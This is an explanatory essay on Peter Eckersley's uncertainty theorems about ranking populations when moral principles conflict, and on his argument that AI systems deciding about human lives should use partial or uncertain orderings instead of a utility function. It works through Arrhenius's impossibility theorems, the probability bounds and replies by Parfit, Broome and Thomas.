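# Peter Eckersley's uncertainty theorems and the case against giving an AGI a utility function

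## What problem in ethics does the argument start from, and what does Eckersley propose?

Peter Eckersley's uncertainty theorems are two mathematical results about how to rank outcomes when moral principles conflict. They come from *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, a short 2019 workshop paper subtitled "or why your AGI should not have a utility function". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Eckersley, an Australian computer scientist who died in 2022, argued that machines making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not use a complete ranking of outcomes from best to worst. His argument starts from population ethics, the part of moral philosophy that compares futures that differ in how many people exist and how well they live. Philosophers in that field have proved that the principles in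 some small sets contradict one another, even though each is very hard to give up. Eckersley took those proofs as evidence of how uncertain we should be about any ranking of such futures.

The work developed over some years. Eckersley credits the late Aaron Swartz, the programmer and activist, with inspiring it and first attempting the problem, and the philosopher Toby Ord with framing the problem in detail. Amanda Askell, who helped with the research, presented an early version as a poster at the machine-learning conference NIPS in December 2017, in a workshop on *Aligned Artificial Intelligence* that Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Jacob Steinhardt and colleagues organised. Eckersley had been chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group. In September 2018 the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that works on AI ethics and safety, made him its first director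 of research. He posted the preprint on 31 December 2018, and the paper appeared the next month in the *Proceedings of the AAAI Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety 2019*, which was held in Honolulu.

### Utility functions and two kinds of ranking

Someone is choosing between three flats. The first costs $900 a month and is 40 minutes from work, the second costs $1,000 and is 50 minutes away, and the third costs $1,100 and is 15 minutes away. If they count each minute of travel as $5 of rent, they can give each flat a single total: $1,100, $1,250 and $1,175. The first flat is best, followed by the third and then the second. At $10 a minute, the totals are $1,300, $1,500 and $1,250, and the third flat is best.

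A rule like this is a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. Ranking outcomes by these numbers produces a total order, a consistent ranking that covers every pair of outcomes. "Consistent" here mainly means that if X is at least as good as Y, and Y is at least as good as Z, then X is at least as good as Z.

Someone who has no rate for converting minutes into dollars can still say that the first flat beats the second, because it is both cheaper and closer. But they cannot rank either of those flats against the third. This is a partial order, a consistent ranking that leaves some pairs unranked. The first and third flats are incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. If they were equally good, a $10 cut in the first flat's rent would make it the better one, but people torn between two flats usually stay torn after a $10 cut.

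Most machine-learning systems optimize a utility function or an equivalent, such as a reward function or loss function. Eckersley objects to using one when the outcomes are human lives, though not in general. His objection rests on the difficulties philosophers meet when they try to write down a total order for populations.

### Four conditions that go round in a circle

A population axiology is a theory of which populations are better than others when both the number of people and their welfare vary. The most obvious one ranks populations by total welfare. It ranks 1,001 people at welfare 1 above ten people at welfare 100, because the totals are 1,001 and 1,000. The same reasoning leads to what the philosopher Derek Parfit named the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of very happy people, some much larger population with lives barely worth living is better. Ranking by average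 welfare avoids this, but it implies that adding people with excellent lives can make a world worse, merely because their lives are slightly less excellent than everyone else's.

Parfit also found that a few harmless-looking steps seem to lead to the Repugnant Conclusion without any assumption that totals are what count. This is his Mere Addition Paradox. The Swedish philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius, whose thesis *Future Generations* (2000) opens with a simplified version of it, went on to prove a series of stricter results. Eckersley uses the simplest of them, and considers it a more compelling version of Parfit's paradox. It has four conditions, all of them with the proviso "other things being equal":

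- The Quality Condition: some population of very happy people, all equally well off, is no worse than any population whose members have lives barely worth living, however many of them there are.
- The Inequality Aversion Condition: take any group at a high welfare level, and any two lower levels. There is some larger group at the lowest level such that putting everyone from both groups at the middle level is at least as good as leaving them unequal.
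- The Egalitarian Dominance Condition: if two populations are the same size, and the first is perfectly equal with every member better off than every member of the second, then the first is better.
- The Dominance Addition Condition: raising the welfare of everyone who already exists, while also adding people whose lives are worth living, does not make a population worse.

Each seems modest. Together they are inconsistent, as four populations are enough to show.

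| Population | Who lives in it | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 people at 100 | 1,000 | 100 |
| A+ | the same 10 at 101, plus 10,000 at 1 | 11,010 | about 1.1 |
| B | 10,010 people at 2 | 20,020 | 2 |
| D | 10,010 people at 3 | 30,030 | 3 |

Start with A and move to A+. The ten original people each gain a point, and 10,000 others come into existence with lives just worth living. Dominance Addition puts A+ no lower than A. In the move from A+ to B the ten lose 990 points between them, the 10,000 gain a point each, and everyone ends up equal. Inequality Aversion puts B at least level with A+. In D the whole population is a point better off than in B, so Egalitarian Dominance puts D above B. It follows that D is better than A. But everyone in D has a life barely worth living, and Quality puts A at least level with D. Written out, with ≥ for "at least as good as":

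D > B ≥ A+ ≥ A ≥ D

which makes D better than itself.

The figures are only for illustration. Inequality Aversion implies that some number of badly-off people is large enough, but it need not be 10,000. Quality implies that there is a suitable happy population, which may have far more than ten members. The proof still works because it starts from whichever population satisfies Quality and adds as many people as needed. In *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems*, the philosopher Teruji Thomas sets out the same chain in general terms: m people at a high level A, then those m people at A + 1 and some number C at 1, then all of them at 2, then all of them at 3.

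Eckersley states Dominance Addition as a condition about not making a population worse. In a total order, "not worse" is equivalent to "at least as good", so the chain above is sound. Thomas points out that the weaker wording is enough for a contradiction in any case. If A were at least as good as D, then A would be better than A+, because D is better than A+, and Dominance Addition rules that out.

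One could object to adding people with very low welfare to a happy population. Parfit himself had doubts about this, and the theorem partly answers them by making the original ten people better off at the same time. Inequality Aversion looks easier to reject, since the ten lose nearly everything that made their lives excellent. One can defend it by arguing that welfare comes in small steps. The fall from 101 to 2 is a long series of tiny losses, and it would be odd if one of them counted for more than any number of gains to people who are worse off. Someone who thinks an excellent life differs in kind from a drab one will still object.

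The first theorem Eckersley presents is an earlier and more elaborate one. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) proved that every total order of populations by welfare has at least one of six unwelcome features. These include the Repugnant Conclusion and the Sadistic Conclusion, the latter being that adding people with miserable lives can be better than adding people with good ones.

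### Why this would matter to a machine

The usual example in machine ethics is the trolley problem, where a self-driving car has to choose whom to hit. Eckersley thinks it has had too much attention, because the engineers' real difficulty is recognising the pedestrian in noisy data, and a car that could foresee the dilemma could nearly always have avoided it. He is concerned with systems that routinely make decisions about people's welfare or existence. An autonomous weapon would have to weigh friendly and enemy soldiers, civilians on both sides, and soldiers who have surrendered. A risk score in a criminal court balances the danger to the public against the harm prison does to defendants and their families. Software that allocates doctors' time, laboratory tests and money in a health system makes trade-offs between some people's length of life, others' quality of life and others' fertility.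 He also includes open-ended AI that acts without its designers' input.

Public agencies already use measures that turn outcomes into numbers. The UK's National Health Service uses quality-adjusted life years, which value each expected year of life according to how good it is. The US Environmental Protection Agency uses the "value of a statistical life", a price for risk based on what people would pay to avoid similar risks. Eckersley holds that the impossibility theorems apply to these measures and to a bureaucracy that follows them rigidly, as well as to an AI that implements them.

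How often a hospital or a court actually comes near the circle is a separate question. Arrhenius wrote that showing the paradox to be a practical problem would take a lot of work in economics, political science and other fields, and neither he nor Eckersley attempted it. Eckersley does conjecture that the problem is general. He thinks the theorems come from trying to serve several goals at once (total welfare, average welfare, the avoidance of suffering), and that the same would happen with freedom, knowledge or fairness. He suspects there are more theorems about welfare only because economists have been modelling it for over a hundred years. He can cite impossibility results about fairness from 2017, one of them concerning tools that predict reoffending. His explanation doesn't quite fit the four-condition theorem, since nobody in A, A+, B or D is suffering. The conflict there is between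 how well people live, how many of them there are, and how equally they share.

### Five ways to respond

Eckersley thinks the paradoxes matter even for today's AI, although they involve enormous populations and today's systems make only small changes to the world. He grants that the stakes are lower, but he thinks the same tensions already arise in bureaucratic decisions, and that a small decision can violate a principle just as a large one can. Keeping a person in the loop helps only to a limited extent, because people also overlook ethical principles, and a series of choices that each looked fine can end badly. He worries most about decision-support tools whose users are not inclined to question them.

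A more popular idea is to have the machine learn its values from people instead of having anybody write them down. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, for example, the machine tries to work out what a person wants from what the person does. Eckersley says that learning from people may be a prudent design choice, but denies that it escapes the theorems. Suppose a supervisor compares the populations above in pairs and gives the four answers that the conditions call for. A neural network that must output a score for each population cannot match all four, because D's score would have to be higher than itself. More training data of the same sort will not help, since the answers themselves conflict. The system will therefore break one of the principles, and which one may depend on accidents of training. Eckersley also worries, in a footnote, that pooling the preferences of people who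 exist now may already bias the system in their favor over people who do not exist yet.

Another option is to look for the right exchange rate between the competing goals, as with the minutes and the dollars, but Eckersley objects that a linear rate that seems sensible for the present population can become meaningless once some new technology allows a much larger one. Suppose a population's score is its total welfare plus 300 times its average. A gets 31,000 and D gets 30,930, so the smaller, happier population narrowly wins, as Quality requires. But if D were ten times larger, with 100,100 people at welfare 3, its score would be 301,200, and the average would no longer matter. Eckersley also doubts that a fixed rate between a total and an average makes conceptual sense.

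More sophisticated formulas have other problems. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng proposed multiplying average welfare by a factor that grows more slowly with each extra person. With one choice of settings, the first person adds 1 to the factor, the second 0.9, the third 0.81 and so on, and the factor never passes 10. A then scores about 651 and no population at welfare 3 can score more than 30, so the formula ranks A above all of them. But A+ scores only about 11, even though everyone in A has gained by the change and the newcomers' lives are worth living, so the formula badly violates Dominance Addition. Arrhenius found a worse result with the same settings. If the world contains one person at welfare 100, the formula ranks adding one person at −1 (a score of about 94) above adding two people at +1 (about 92). Eckersley's verdict also covers more elaborate schemes, such as an imaginary parliament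 in which ethical theories vote, because the theorems apply to any scheme that produces a total order.

The remaining option is to accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as many population ethicists do. The philosopher Michael Huemer, for example, has defended the Repugnant Conclusion. Eckersley says that with so much uncertainty, and no political consensus about which conclusion to accept, it would "at present, be irresponsible" to build one into a machine. He doesn't claim that a total order which accepts the Repugnant Conclusion is incoherent, and it isn't, since adding up welfare is consistent. His objection is a judgement about what designers may take it upon themselves to decide, not a theorem, and without it his premises would allow an ordinary utility function. He can draw some support from Arrhenius (2011), who proved a further impossibility result in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory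 Population Ethics* without requiring that a theory avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Someone who accepts that conclusion may therefore have to accept other unwelcome ones too.

Eckersley chooses to make the objective itself uncertain, and he offers two mathematical forms for this. The first is a partial order, which leaves some pairs of outcomes unranked. In an example from MIT Technology Review's *Giving algorithms a sense of uncertainty could make them more ethical*, a system ranks both friendly soldiers and friendly civilians above enemy soldiers, but doesn't rank the two friendly groups against each other. The second, which he calls an uncertain ordering, gives the probability that one outcome is better than another for each pair. For example, it might assign a three-quarters probability that friendly soldiers should come before friendly civilians and a one-quarter probability of the reverse.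 He proves a theorem for each form about the minimum uncertainty needed.

Some systems already let a person answer "I don't know" or "I don't mind" when asked to compare two actions. Eckersley notes that their designers treat the first answer as missing information and the second as a near tie, and still construct a total order. He thinks the person might also be torn between aims that cannot be traded off at any exchange rate. He told MIT Technology Review, "We as humans want multiple incompatible things."

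## What do the two uncertainty theorems prove?

Both of Eckersley's theorems are about circles of rankings such as D > B ≥ A+ ≥ A ≥ D. Each sets a minimum on how much doubt a consistent ranking must contain if nobody wants to reject outright any of the principles behind the circle. In the worked example, A is the ten very happy people, A+ makes them slightly happier and adds 10,000 lives barely worth living, B puts everyone at welfare 2, and D puts everyone at welfare 3. Each comparison, or step, in the circle rests on one principle: D > B on Egalitarian Dominance, B ≥ A+ on Inequality Aversion, A+ ≥ A on Dominance Addition, and A ≥ D on Quality.

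### Partial orders: at least two open steps

In a partial order, a comparison can have four results: better, worse, equally good or incomparable. Suppose a principle requires x to be at least as good as y. A ranking satisfies the principle if it puts x above or level with y, and violates it if it puts x below y. If the ranking leaves x and y incomparable, it does neither, and Eckersley calls this uncertain satisfaction.

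The theorem shows that at least two steps must be open, so we can't leave one open in this way and keep the other three. Eckersley credits the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah with the idea for the proof. Suppose Quality is the only open step, so that A and D are incomparable. The other three steps give D > B ≥ A+ ≥ A, so by transitivity D is better than A. This contradicts the assumption that A and D are incomparable, and it violates Quality. The same argument works whichever step is open and however long the circle is, because the remaining steps form a chain that connects the two ends of the gap and so ranks them.

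Leaving both Dominance Addition and Inequality Aversion open removes the contradiction. The remaining ordering is A ≥ D > B, with A+ unranked against the other three. Eckersley notes that Arrhenius had considered a more sweeping answer in 2004, in which moral theory would give no answers at all in cyclical cases, much as quantum mechanics does not fix both the position and the velocity of an electron. That would involve far more uncertainty than is needed to break the cycle.

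However, the ranking just described leaves more than two pairs incomparable. Four populations make six pairs, and two of those (A with B, and A+ with D) are not steps on the circle. A+ is also incomparable with D. If A+ were at least as good as D, it would be better than B, and if D were at least as good as A+, A would be at least as good as A+ too. Either result would settle a comparison that the ranking leaves open. So three of the six pairs are incomparable, because A+ is incomparable with each of the other populations.

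If someone keeps the two dominance principles and leaves Quality and Inequality Aversion open, the circle splits into two pieces, D > B and A+ ≥ A. Neither population in one piece is comparable with either in the other, so four of the six pairs are incomparable. Whenever exactly two steps are open, every outcome on one side of the break is incomparable with every outcome on the other, by the same reasoning as for A+ and D. On a circle of ten outcomes, between 9 and 25 of the 45 pairs are incomparable, depending on where the two gaps are. The number of open principles therefore understates how often a machine would have no ranking to go on.

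### Uncertain orderings: a minimum chance of breaking a principle

In an uncertain ordering, P(a > b) is the probability that a is better than b on the evidence so far, and P(b > a) is 1 − P(a > b). Eckersley leaves out ties for simplicity, so two outcomes that seem equally good each have a 0.5 probability of being better. These probabilities can express uncertainty about which complete ranking is correct. He adds that the model also suits someone who thinks we could never know. Either way, the probabilities describe how belief is spread over complete rankings, each of which is consistent.

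Eckersley's derivation starts with three outcomes, x, y and z. If x is better than z, then x is better than y or y is better than z, since otherwise z would be at least as good as y, and y at least as good as x. So P(x > z) is at most P(x > y) + P(y > z). He extends this to a chain of any length and then applies it to the circle.

Let v be the probability of breaking each of the first three steps, D > B, B > A+ and A+ > A. A ranking can put A above D, as Quality requires, only if it breaks at least one of these steps, which has probability at most 3v. The probability of breaking Quality is therefore at least 1 − 3v. This bound rises as v falls, so the largest of the four probabilities is smallest when v = 1 − 3v, which gives v = 1/4. On a circle with n steps, the same calculation gives 1/n.

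In the workshop paper, Eckersley writes the bound as 1/(n + 1). This is the same result because he numbers the steps from 0 to n, so a four-step circle has n = 3.

A quicker argument gives the same result. No consistent complete ranking can respect the whole circle, so every ranking breaks at least one step. The average number of broken steps, weighting each ranking by its probability, is therefore at least 1. This average equals the sum of the probabilities that a ranking breaks each of the n steps. Since these n probabilities add up to at least 1, at least one of them is 1/n or more.

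No better bound is possible, because four rankings with a probability of 1/4 each reach it exactly. Each starts at a different point on the circle and goes round until the next step would close it:

| Ranking, best first | Principle it breaks | Rule that ranks the four this way |
|---|---|---|
| D, B, A+, A | Quality | Total welfare |
| A, D, B, A+ | Dominance Addition | Average welfare |
| A+, A, D, B | Inequality Aversion | Welfare of the best-off person |
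| B, A+, A, D | Egalitarian Dominance | None that anyone defends |

Every step holds in three of the four rankings, so each principle has a 3/4 probability of being respected. The two pairs that are not steps are equally likely to fall in either order, because A is above B in two rankings and below it in the other two, and the same is true of A+ and D.

Three of these rankings belong to recognisable theories. Ranking by the best-off person is the Maximax principle, which Arrhenius (1999) used in *An Impossibility Theorem in Population Axiology with Weak Ordering Assumptions* as an example of a theory that ignores inequality. If we keep only the comparisons on which the average-welfare and best-off rankings agree, we get A > D > B with A+ incomparable to all three, which is exactly the partial order described earlier. So a partial order can result from requiring several complete rankings to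 agree, although the probabilities also show how the rankings split where they disagree.

### An older result about voting

The 1/n bound is much older than the paper. Usiskin (1964), in *Max-Min Probabilities in the Voting Paradox*, considered an election in which a third of the voters rank three candidates X, Y, Z, another third rank them Y, Z, X, and the rest rank them Z, X, Y. Two-thirds of the voters then prefer X to Y, two-thirds prefer Y to Z, and two-thirds prefer Z to X. Usiskin found that with n candidates, the smallest of these majorities can be at most (n − 1)/n. With four candidates that is 3/4, and the four rankings in the table correspond to four equal blocs of voters. Eckersley's contribution is to interpret the voters' rankings as possible moral rankings.

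Usiskin also solved a harder version, relevant to system design, in which the machine gives each population its own uncertain score and the errors in the scores are independent of one another. The smallest probability on a four-step circle can then be no higher than 2/3, so at least one principle has at least a 1/3 chance of being broken, up from 1/4. Lengthening the circle also helps less, because the best attainable figure approaches 3/4 but never exceeds it. To reach Eckersley's bound, the uncertainties about different populations have to be linked, as they are when each possibility is a whole moral theory.

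Psychologists have used the inequality for three outcomes to test whether people's choices are consistent. They call it the triangle inequality and usually write it as P(x > y) + P(y > z) − P(x > z) ≤ 1, which is a rearrangement of Eckersley's version. Under this test, someone's choices can vary from one moment to the next and still be consistent, if each choice comes from some complete ranking and only the ranking varies.

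A system trained on pairwise comparisons can easily fail this test. If it outputs 0.9 for each of the four steps, the chances of breaking a step add up to only 0.4. Any probability distribution over complete rankings would make them add up to at least 1, so none could produce these outputs. Eckersley acknowledges that real systems could output such values and says their preferences would then be self-contradictory.

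Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, found that some language models do this with much simpler choices. They gave 20 open-weight models pairs of gambles drawn from sets of five, in 30 combinations of gamble set and question format. The average model satisfied the inequality in 25 to 28 of the 30, depending on the temperature, the setting that controls how random its output is. The average was 28 at the highest temperature, where the probabilities move towards 0.5, and choosing at random on every pair satisfies the inequality automatically. They also tested twelve of the models with a record of their ten latest choices in view, and the average for those models fell from 26.4 to 16.7. These choices were about small sums of money, and no model had more than 70 billion parameters, so we can't infer from the figures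 how often a stronger system would contradict itself about populations.

With up to five options, pairwise probabilities are consistent if they satisfy the triangle inequality and the basic rules of probability. With more options, the number of conditions grows rapidly. *Primary Facets of Order Polytopes* (Doignon and Rexhep, 2015) gives the known counts as 40 inequalities for five options, 910 for six, 87,472 for seven, and at least 488 million for eight. A designer can avoid checking them by storing a weighted set of complete rankings and calculating the pairwise probabilities from it, as in the table above, which guarantees consistency. Eckersley thinks this may be computationally inconvenient for a system that is still learning. He suggests that such a system aim for consistency and keep a record of past choices it may come to regret.

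### How much the bounds depend on the wording

Eckersley's general definition of a cyclic impossibility theorem needs a small correction, because at least one step in the circle must rank one outcome strictly above another. He writes every step as a weak ranking, meaning "at least as good as" or its reverse, and says that the circle violates transitivity, but a circle of weak rankings is consistent if all the outcomes are equally good. Arrhenius called the view that all populations are equally good the Complete Indifference Principle, and pointed out that it satisfies all his conditions except Egalitarian Dominance. In the four-population circle, Egalitarian Dominance supplies the strict step by ranking D above B. Both theorems hold once the definition requires a strict step.

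A larger difficulty comes from Dominance Addition, which, as Eckersley words it, requires only that the change "doesn't make a population worse". If A+ and A are incomparable, A+ is not worse than A, so the ranking fully satisfies the principle. The ranking that isolates A+ therefore leaves two steps open but only one principle, Inequality Aversion, uncertainly satisfied. The theorem's "two or more constraints" is correct only if every principle requires "at least as good as". Still, no ranking can fully satisfy every principle because, as Thomas points out, the weaker wording is enough for a contradiction.

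Even this result depends on the stronger wording of Quality. Eckersley's version requires the happy population to be at least as good as the larger one. If Quality required only that the happy population be no worse, a ranking could satisfy all four principles without any uncertainty by putting D > B ≥ A+ and leaving A incomparable with all three. Much of the paradox therefore depends on whether we are convinced that A is at least as good as D, or merely that D isn't better than A. These claims are equivalent in a complete ranking, but not in a partial one.

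A different weakness of the probability bound is that it shrinks as the circle gets longer. The first theorem that Thomas reconstructs, for example, replaces Inequality Aversion and Dominance Addition with Quantity, the principle that a large enough increase in population size can make up for a small drop in everyone's welfare. The proof applies Quantity 98 times to get from welfare 100 to welfare 2, one point at a time. Egalitarian Dominance then raises everyone's welfare from 2 to 3, and Quality closes the circle. These 100 steps give a bound of only 1/100, which sounds like a negligible amount of doubt.

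But there are only three principles. Every complete ranking breaks at least one of them somewhere on the circle, so their probabilities of being broken somewhere add up to at least 1, and at least one of these probabilities is 1/3 or more. With p principles, at least one has a probability of 1/p or more, however many times the proof uses each. A machine could be more than 99% sure of every application of Quantity and still have a one-in-three chance of violating it somewhere. The distinction between a principle and its applications also affects the partial-order theorem, since Eckersley assigns a separate constraint to each step. On Thomas's circle, both of the open steps could be applications of Quantity, in which case the other two principles would hold without exception.

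### Where to put the doubt

The table spreads the doubt evenly across its four rankings. Oddly, this gives a 1/4 chance that B is better than D, although the two populations are the same size and everyone in D is better off. Nobody doubts Egalitarian Dominance to that extent. Arrhenius calls it "as uncontroversial as it gets in population axiology", but he describes the Mere Addition Principle, a close relative of Dominance Addition, as controversial.

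The theorem sets a minimum only for the largest of the four probabilities, so the doubt need not be spread evenly. Changing the weights on the four rankings can divide it in any proportions that add up to 1. Anyone who is certain of Egalitarian Dominance can drop the last ranking in the table and give the other three a probability of 1/3 each, which raises the bound for the remaining principles from 1/4 to 1/3. If two principles are certain, at least one of the other two has a probability of 1/2 or more of being broken. If three are certain, the fourth is certainly false, which leaves us with something like total welfare and its Repugnant Conclusion. This is the probabilistic version of the rule that one open step is never enough. Eckersley lists degrees of violation and weights for the different constraints among the topics for further work.

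### One circle and all populations

The partial-order theorem gives a necessary condition on a single circle, not a ranking of all possible populations. Any population lies on many circles, because A+ could add 10,000 people, 20,000 or a billion. Leaving two steps open on each circle separately might not produce one consistent ranking. Eckersley says that a theory by the philosopher John Broome, in which the welfare level that makes a life worth adding is vague, appears to meet the bounds, but doesn't work through the details.

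A ranking can satisfy all the principles for every population. Such a ranking counts one population as at least as good as another only when its average is at least as high and its best-off person is at least as well off. Both measures obey Quality and Egalitarian Dominance for all populations, so the combined ranking does too. When Dominance Addition applies, the best-off person always gains, so the new population is never worse. When Inequality Aversion applies, the best-off lose, but the average rises if there are enough people at the bottom, so the two populations are incomparable and the principle is not violated.

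The ranking is still terrible. Start with ten people at welfare 100. Adding one person at −100 lowers the average to about 82, while adding 100 people at 50 lowers it to about 55. The best-off person is at 100 in both cases, so the ranking puts adding the one miserable life above adding the 100 people, without any uncertainty. This is the Sadistic Conclusion, and none of the four principles rules it out. A designer who wanted to exclude it would have to add another principle, which would create more circles with their own minimum of doubt.

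Arrhenius's impossibility results already cover partial orders. His 1999 theorem allows for incomparable populations, and so does his 2011 work, which defines a population axiology as a ranking that need not be complete. If a principle requires A to be at least as good as D and the ranking leaves them incomparable, the ranking fails the principle by his definitions. Eckersley's first theorem avoids the impossibility only by counting this as uncertain satisfaction instead of failure.

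## Does an uncertain ranking remove the paradoxes, and how does it relate to moral uncertainty?

Counting an open comparison as uncertain satisfaction is convincing only if we can believe that the comparison really has no answer. In his last years, Derek Parfit came to think that many comparisons between populations have no answer, and he hoped this would block the argument for the Repugnant Conclusion.

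### Parfit's imprecise comparisons

We can compare composers with scientists, since Bach was clearly a greater genius than many bad scientists, but nobody thinks that Bach and Einstein might be exactly equal in genius. Parfit called such pairs "imprecisely equally good", which makes them incomparable in Eckersley's sense. This relation is not transitive. Being a successful writer might be no better than being a doctor, and being a doctor no better than being a slightly less successful writer, yet the first writing career is plainly better than the second. Parfit thought that even someone who knew all the facts would find no exact answer in such cases.

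Parfit at first attributed the imprecision to the difficulty of comparing populations of different sizes. Arrhenius (2016) criticised that version in *Population Ethics and Different-Number-Based Imprecision*, and privately urged Parfit to appeal to conflicts between values instead. Parfit switched at the last minute, so the criticism appeared in the same journal issue as his paper, which no longer contained the criticised view. Arrhenius (2022) answered the revised proposal in *Population Ethics and Conflict-of-Value Imprecision*, after Parfit's death.

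Parfit's revised proposal concerns a more gradual version of the argument. Everyone in A is very well off. In A+ the original people rise to a welfare level of 101 and newcomers join them at 95. In B everyone is at 99. Repeating these two moves leads from B to B+ and C, and eventually to Z, where a huge number of people have lives barely worth living. Parfit accepted that A+ is better than A. But he suggested that B and A+ are incomparable, because B has more total welfare and equality but the best things in people's lives are slightly worse there. If such populations are incomparable, the argument doesn't establish how A compares with Z, and we can still believe that A is better. Parfit admitted that it seems implausible for so slight a loss to stop B from being better, but he found the Repugnant Conclusion much harder to believe.

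Eckersley's theorem requires at least two open steps, so one such comparison would not have been enough for Parfit. His argument leaves open every step that equalizes people's welfare.

### Where the conflict of values runs out

Arrhenius doubts that there is any conflict between B and A+. In B, the best-off fall from 101 to 99, while the others gain four points. If welfare depends on the best things in life, B has more of them in total and on average. The two populations could also contain the same good things and differ only in that pain and suffering are shared more equally in B.

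A defender of Parfit can reply that the conflict comes later. Before people reach a life of muzak and potatoes (Parfit's picture of a drab existence), they must lose art, science and deep friendship, and the open steps, of which only two are needed, could occur there. But a life can also become barely worth living while keeping all its best parts. Arrhenius imagines sixty splendid years followed by twenty of horrible suffering. Parfit called a population of such people "Roller-Coaster Z" and set aside the questions it raises.

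It causes a serious problem. Suppose every step down the slide leaves the good things alone and adds only suffering. Each levelling step then adds a little pain for some people and reduces pain for others by at least as much, which is a conflict between people but hardly between values. If those steps hold, Roller-Coaster Z is better than A. Egalitarian Dominance then ranks a drab population of the same size, in which everyone is slightly better off than in Roller-Coaster Z, higher still. This brings back the drab version of the Repugnant Conclusion, which Parfit most wanted to avoid.

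One might still object to Inequality Aversion, since it lets many tiny gains outweigh a few enormous losses. Arrhenius replaces it with a weaker condition, Non-Elitism, under which a slight loss for one of the best-off people can be compensated by gains at least as large for some number of the worst-off. Repeating this many times produces the same levelling without setting a large loss against small gains. He also thinks that even if one person's slight loss were incomparable with one other person's gain, the comparison should become clear as we add more people who gain. Broome calls incomparability "greedy" when it persists no matter how many people are on one side.

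### Vague levels

Broome's theory, which Eckersley cites as a plausible example of an uncertain ranking, treats the neutral level of welfare as vague. Each life adds its welfare minus this level to a population's total value. If the level could be anything from 0 to 10, for example, we could rank one population above another only when its total is higher at every level in that range.

In the original circle, A+, B and D are the same size, so they rank D > B > A+ at any neutral level. At a neutral level of 0, A is worse than the other three, scoring 1,000 against 11,010 for A+. At 10, A is better than all three, scoring 900 against −70,070 for D, the best of them. A is therefore incomparable with the rest. This leaves two steps undecided, Dominance Addition and Quality, and two is the minimum that Eckersley proved.

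But the incomparability is greedy. Even if each of the ten original people gained 1,000 points on the way to A+, instead of one, A+ and A would still be incomparable, because at a neutral level of 10 the newcomers subtract 90,000. The theory also does not imply that adding 100 people at welfare 5 is better than adding one person at −100. Dominance Addition and the rejection of sadism are no longer false, but they are much weaker than most people would want. Thomas (2016) notes in *Topics in Population Ethics* that Broome himself recognizes that a vague neutral level only partly reduces the theorems' impact.

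Thomas thinks vagueness can do more to resolve the paradoxes. Many impossibility proofs resemble the puzzle about tall trees: if a tree is tall, a tree one millimetre shorter must be tall too, and so on down to the seedlings. Since seedlings aren't tall, we conclude that "tall" is vague and that the rule fails somewhere, though at no definite height. The principle of Quantity, on which a larger population can always make up for a slight drop in welfare, may fail in the same way.

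He illustrates this with a toy theory. A life counts as very good above some sufficiency threshold and very bad far enough below zero. The theory ranks populations by the number of very good lives minus the number of very bad ones, and total welfare breaks ties. If the sufficiency threshold could be anywhere from 30 to 79, each one-point drop in that range crosses it on only one of the fifty possibilities. Quantity certainly fails somewhere, but each application of it is nearly true, which may explain why each step looks so convincing.

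The toy theory does not help in the same way with Eckersley's four-condition theorem. Wherever the threshold is, A+ contains ten very good lives and B contains none, so the theory ranks A+ above B and violates Inequality Aversion. Thomas is willing to reject that condition. He doubts that barely noticeable benefits, however many people receive them, could make up for the loss of all real joy in the world. He also argues that the condition has little to do with equality, since it rules out some theories but permits others that treat inequality the same way.

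He is less optimistic about theories of this general kind. Parfit held both that extra lives worth living add value that never diminishes and that enough excellent lives are better than any number of drab ones. Let Z+ be ten times as large as Z, and compare Z+ for certain with a gamble that yields A one time in a trillion and Z otherwise. Surely Z+ is better. But then A can exceed Z in value by less than a trillion times the gap between Z and Z+. If extra lives never lose value, a large enough drab population exceeds Z by more than that, and is therefore better than A. The argument doesn't need precise values, but it assumes that we can weigh differences in value against probabilities. Someone determined to keep Parfit's view would have to attack that assumption.

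### Two exits that keep a complete ranking

We could also keep a complete ranking and deny that finitely many small steps connect a wonderful life with a drab one. Carlson (2015), in *On Some Impossibility Theorems in Population Ethics*, shows that Arrhenius's favourite theorem assumes such a chain and that Arrhenius gives weak reasons for the assumption. A story by the philosopher Roger Crisp makes the denial attractive. A soul waiting to be born can choose the life of the composer Haydn or that of a contented oyster, which will live for as long as the soul likes. Each extra day improves the oyster's life a little, yet many people think no number of days would make it as good as Haydn's.

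A theory can reflect this by counting goods such as love, autonomy and meaning separately from pleasure. The population with more of these higher goods is better, and pleasure only breaks ties. This theory, Lexical Totalism, avoids the Repugnant Conclusion and satisfies every condition in four of Arrhenius's six theorems. It violates Inequality Aversion, but the best support for that condition is its derivation from Non-Elitism, which fails without small steps.

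Thomas also raises this objection, but gives a good argument against it. If we replace the bliss in a life of a hundred blissful years with neutral experience, one millisecond at a time, no single replacement matters much, but after about three trillion almost nothing good remains. Defenders of the theory can answer that a very good life may need several goods at once, so losing one of them altogether is a large drop.

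Thornley (2021), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)*, avoids having to settle what welfare consists of. Even if there are gaps between levels of welfare, risk can still increase in tiny steps. He asks someone to accept a 10⁻¹⁰⁰ increase in the risk of losing autonomy, rather than the loss itself, for the sake of many small pleasures. A coin with that chance of heads, tossed a million times every millisecond since the Big Bang, would have less than a 10⁻⁷³ chance of landing heads once. If a large enough benefit to other people can justify each such increase, then 10¹⁰⁰ of them turn a negligible risk into a certainty, and the impossibility theorems apply again to choices under risk. A supporter of Lexical Totalism must say that no amount of pleasure for others could justify a single increase. That is very hard to accept,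 and every real decision about populations involves risk.

The other way to escape the paradoxes is to accept the Repugnant Conclusion, as Huemer does. Eckersley objected to this partly because there was too little agreement about the conclusion. But in a 2021 joint statement in *Utilitas*, 29 philosophers and economists agreed that a theory of population ethics is not inadequate merely because it implies the Repugnant Conclusion. One of them was Toby Ord, who had helped Eckersley frame the problem. The statement weakens the case for treating avoidance of the conclusion as a fixed requirement, though it does not endorse the conclusion, let alone recommend programming it into a hospital's software.

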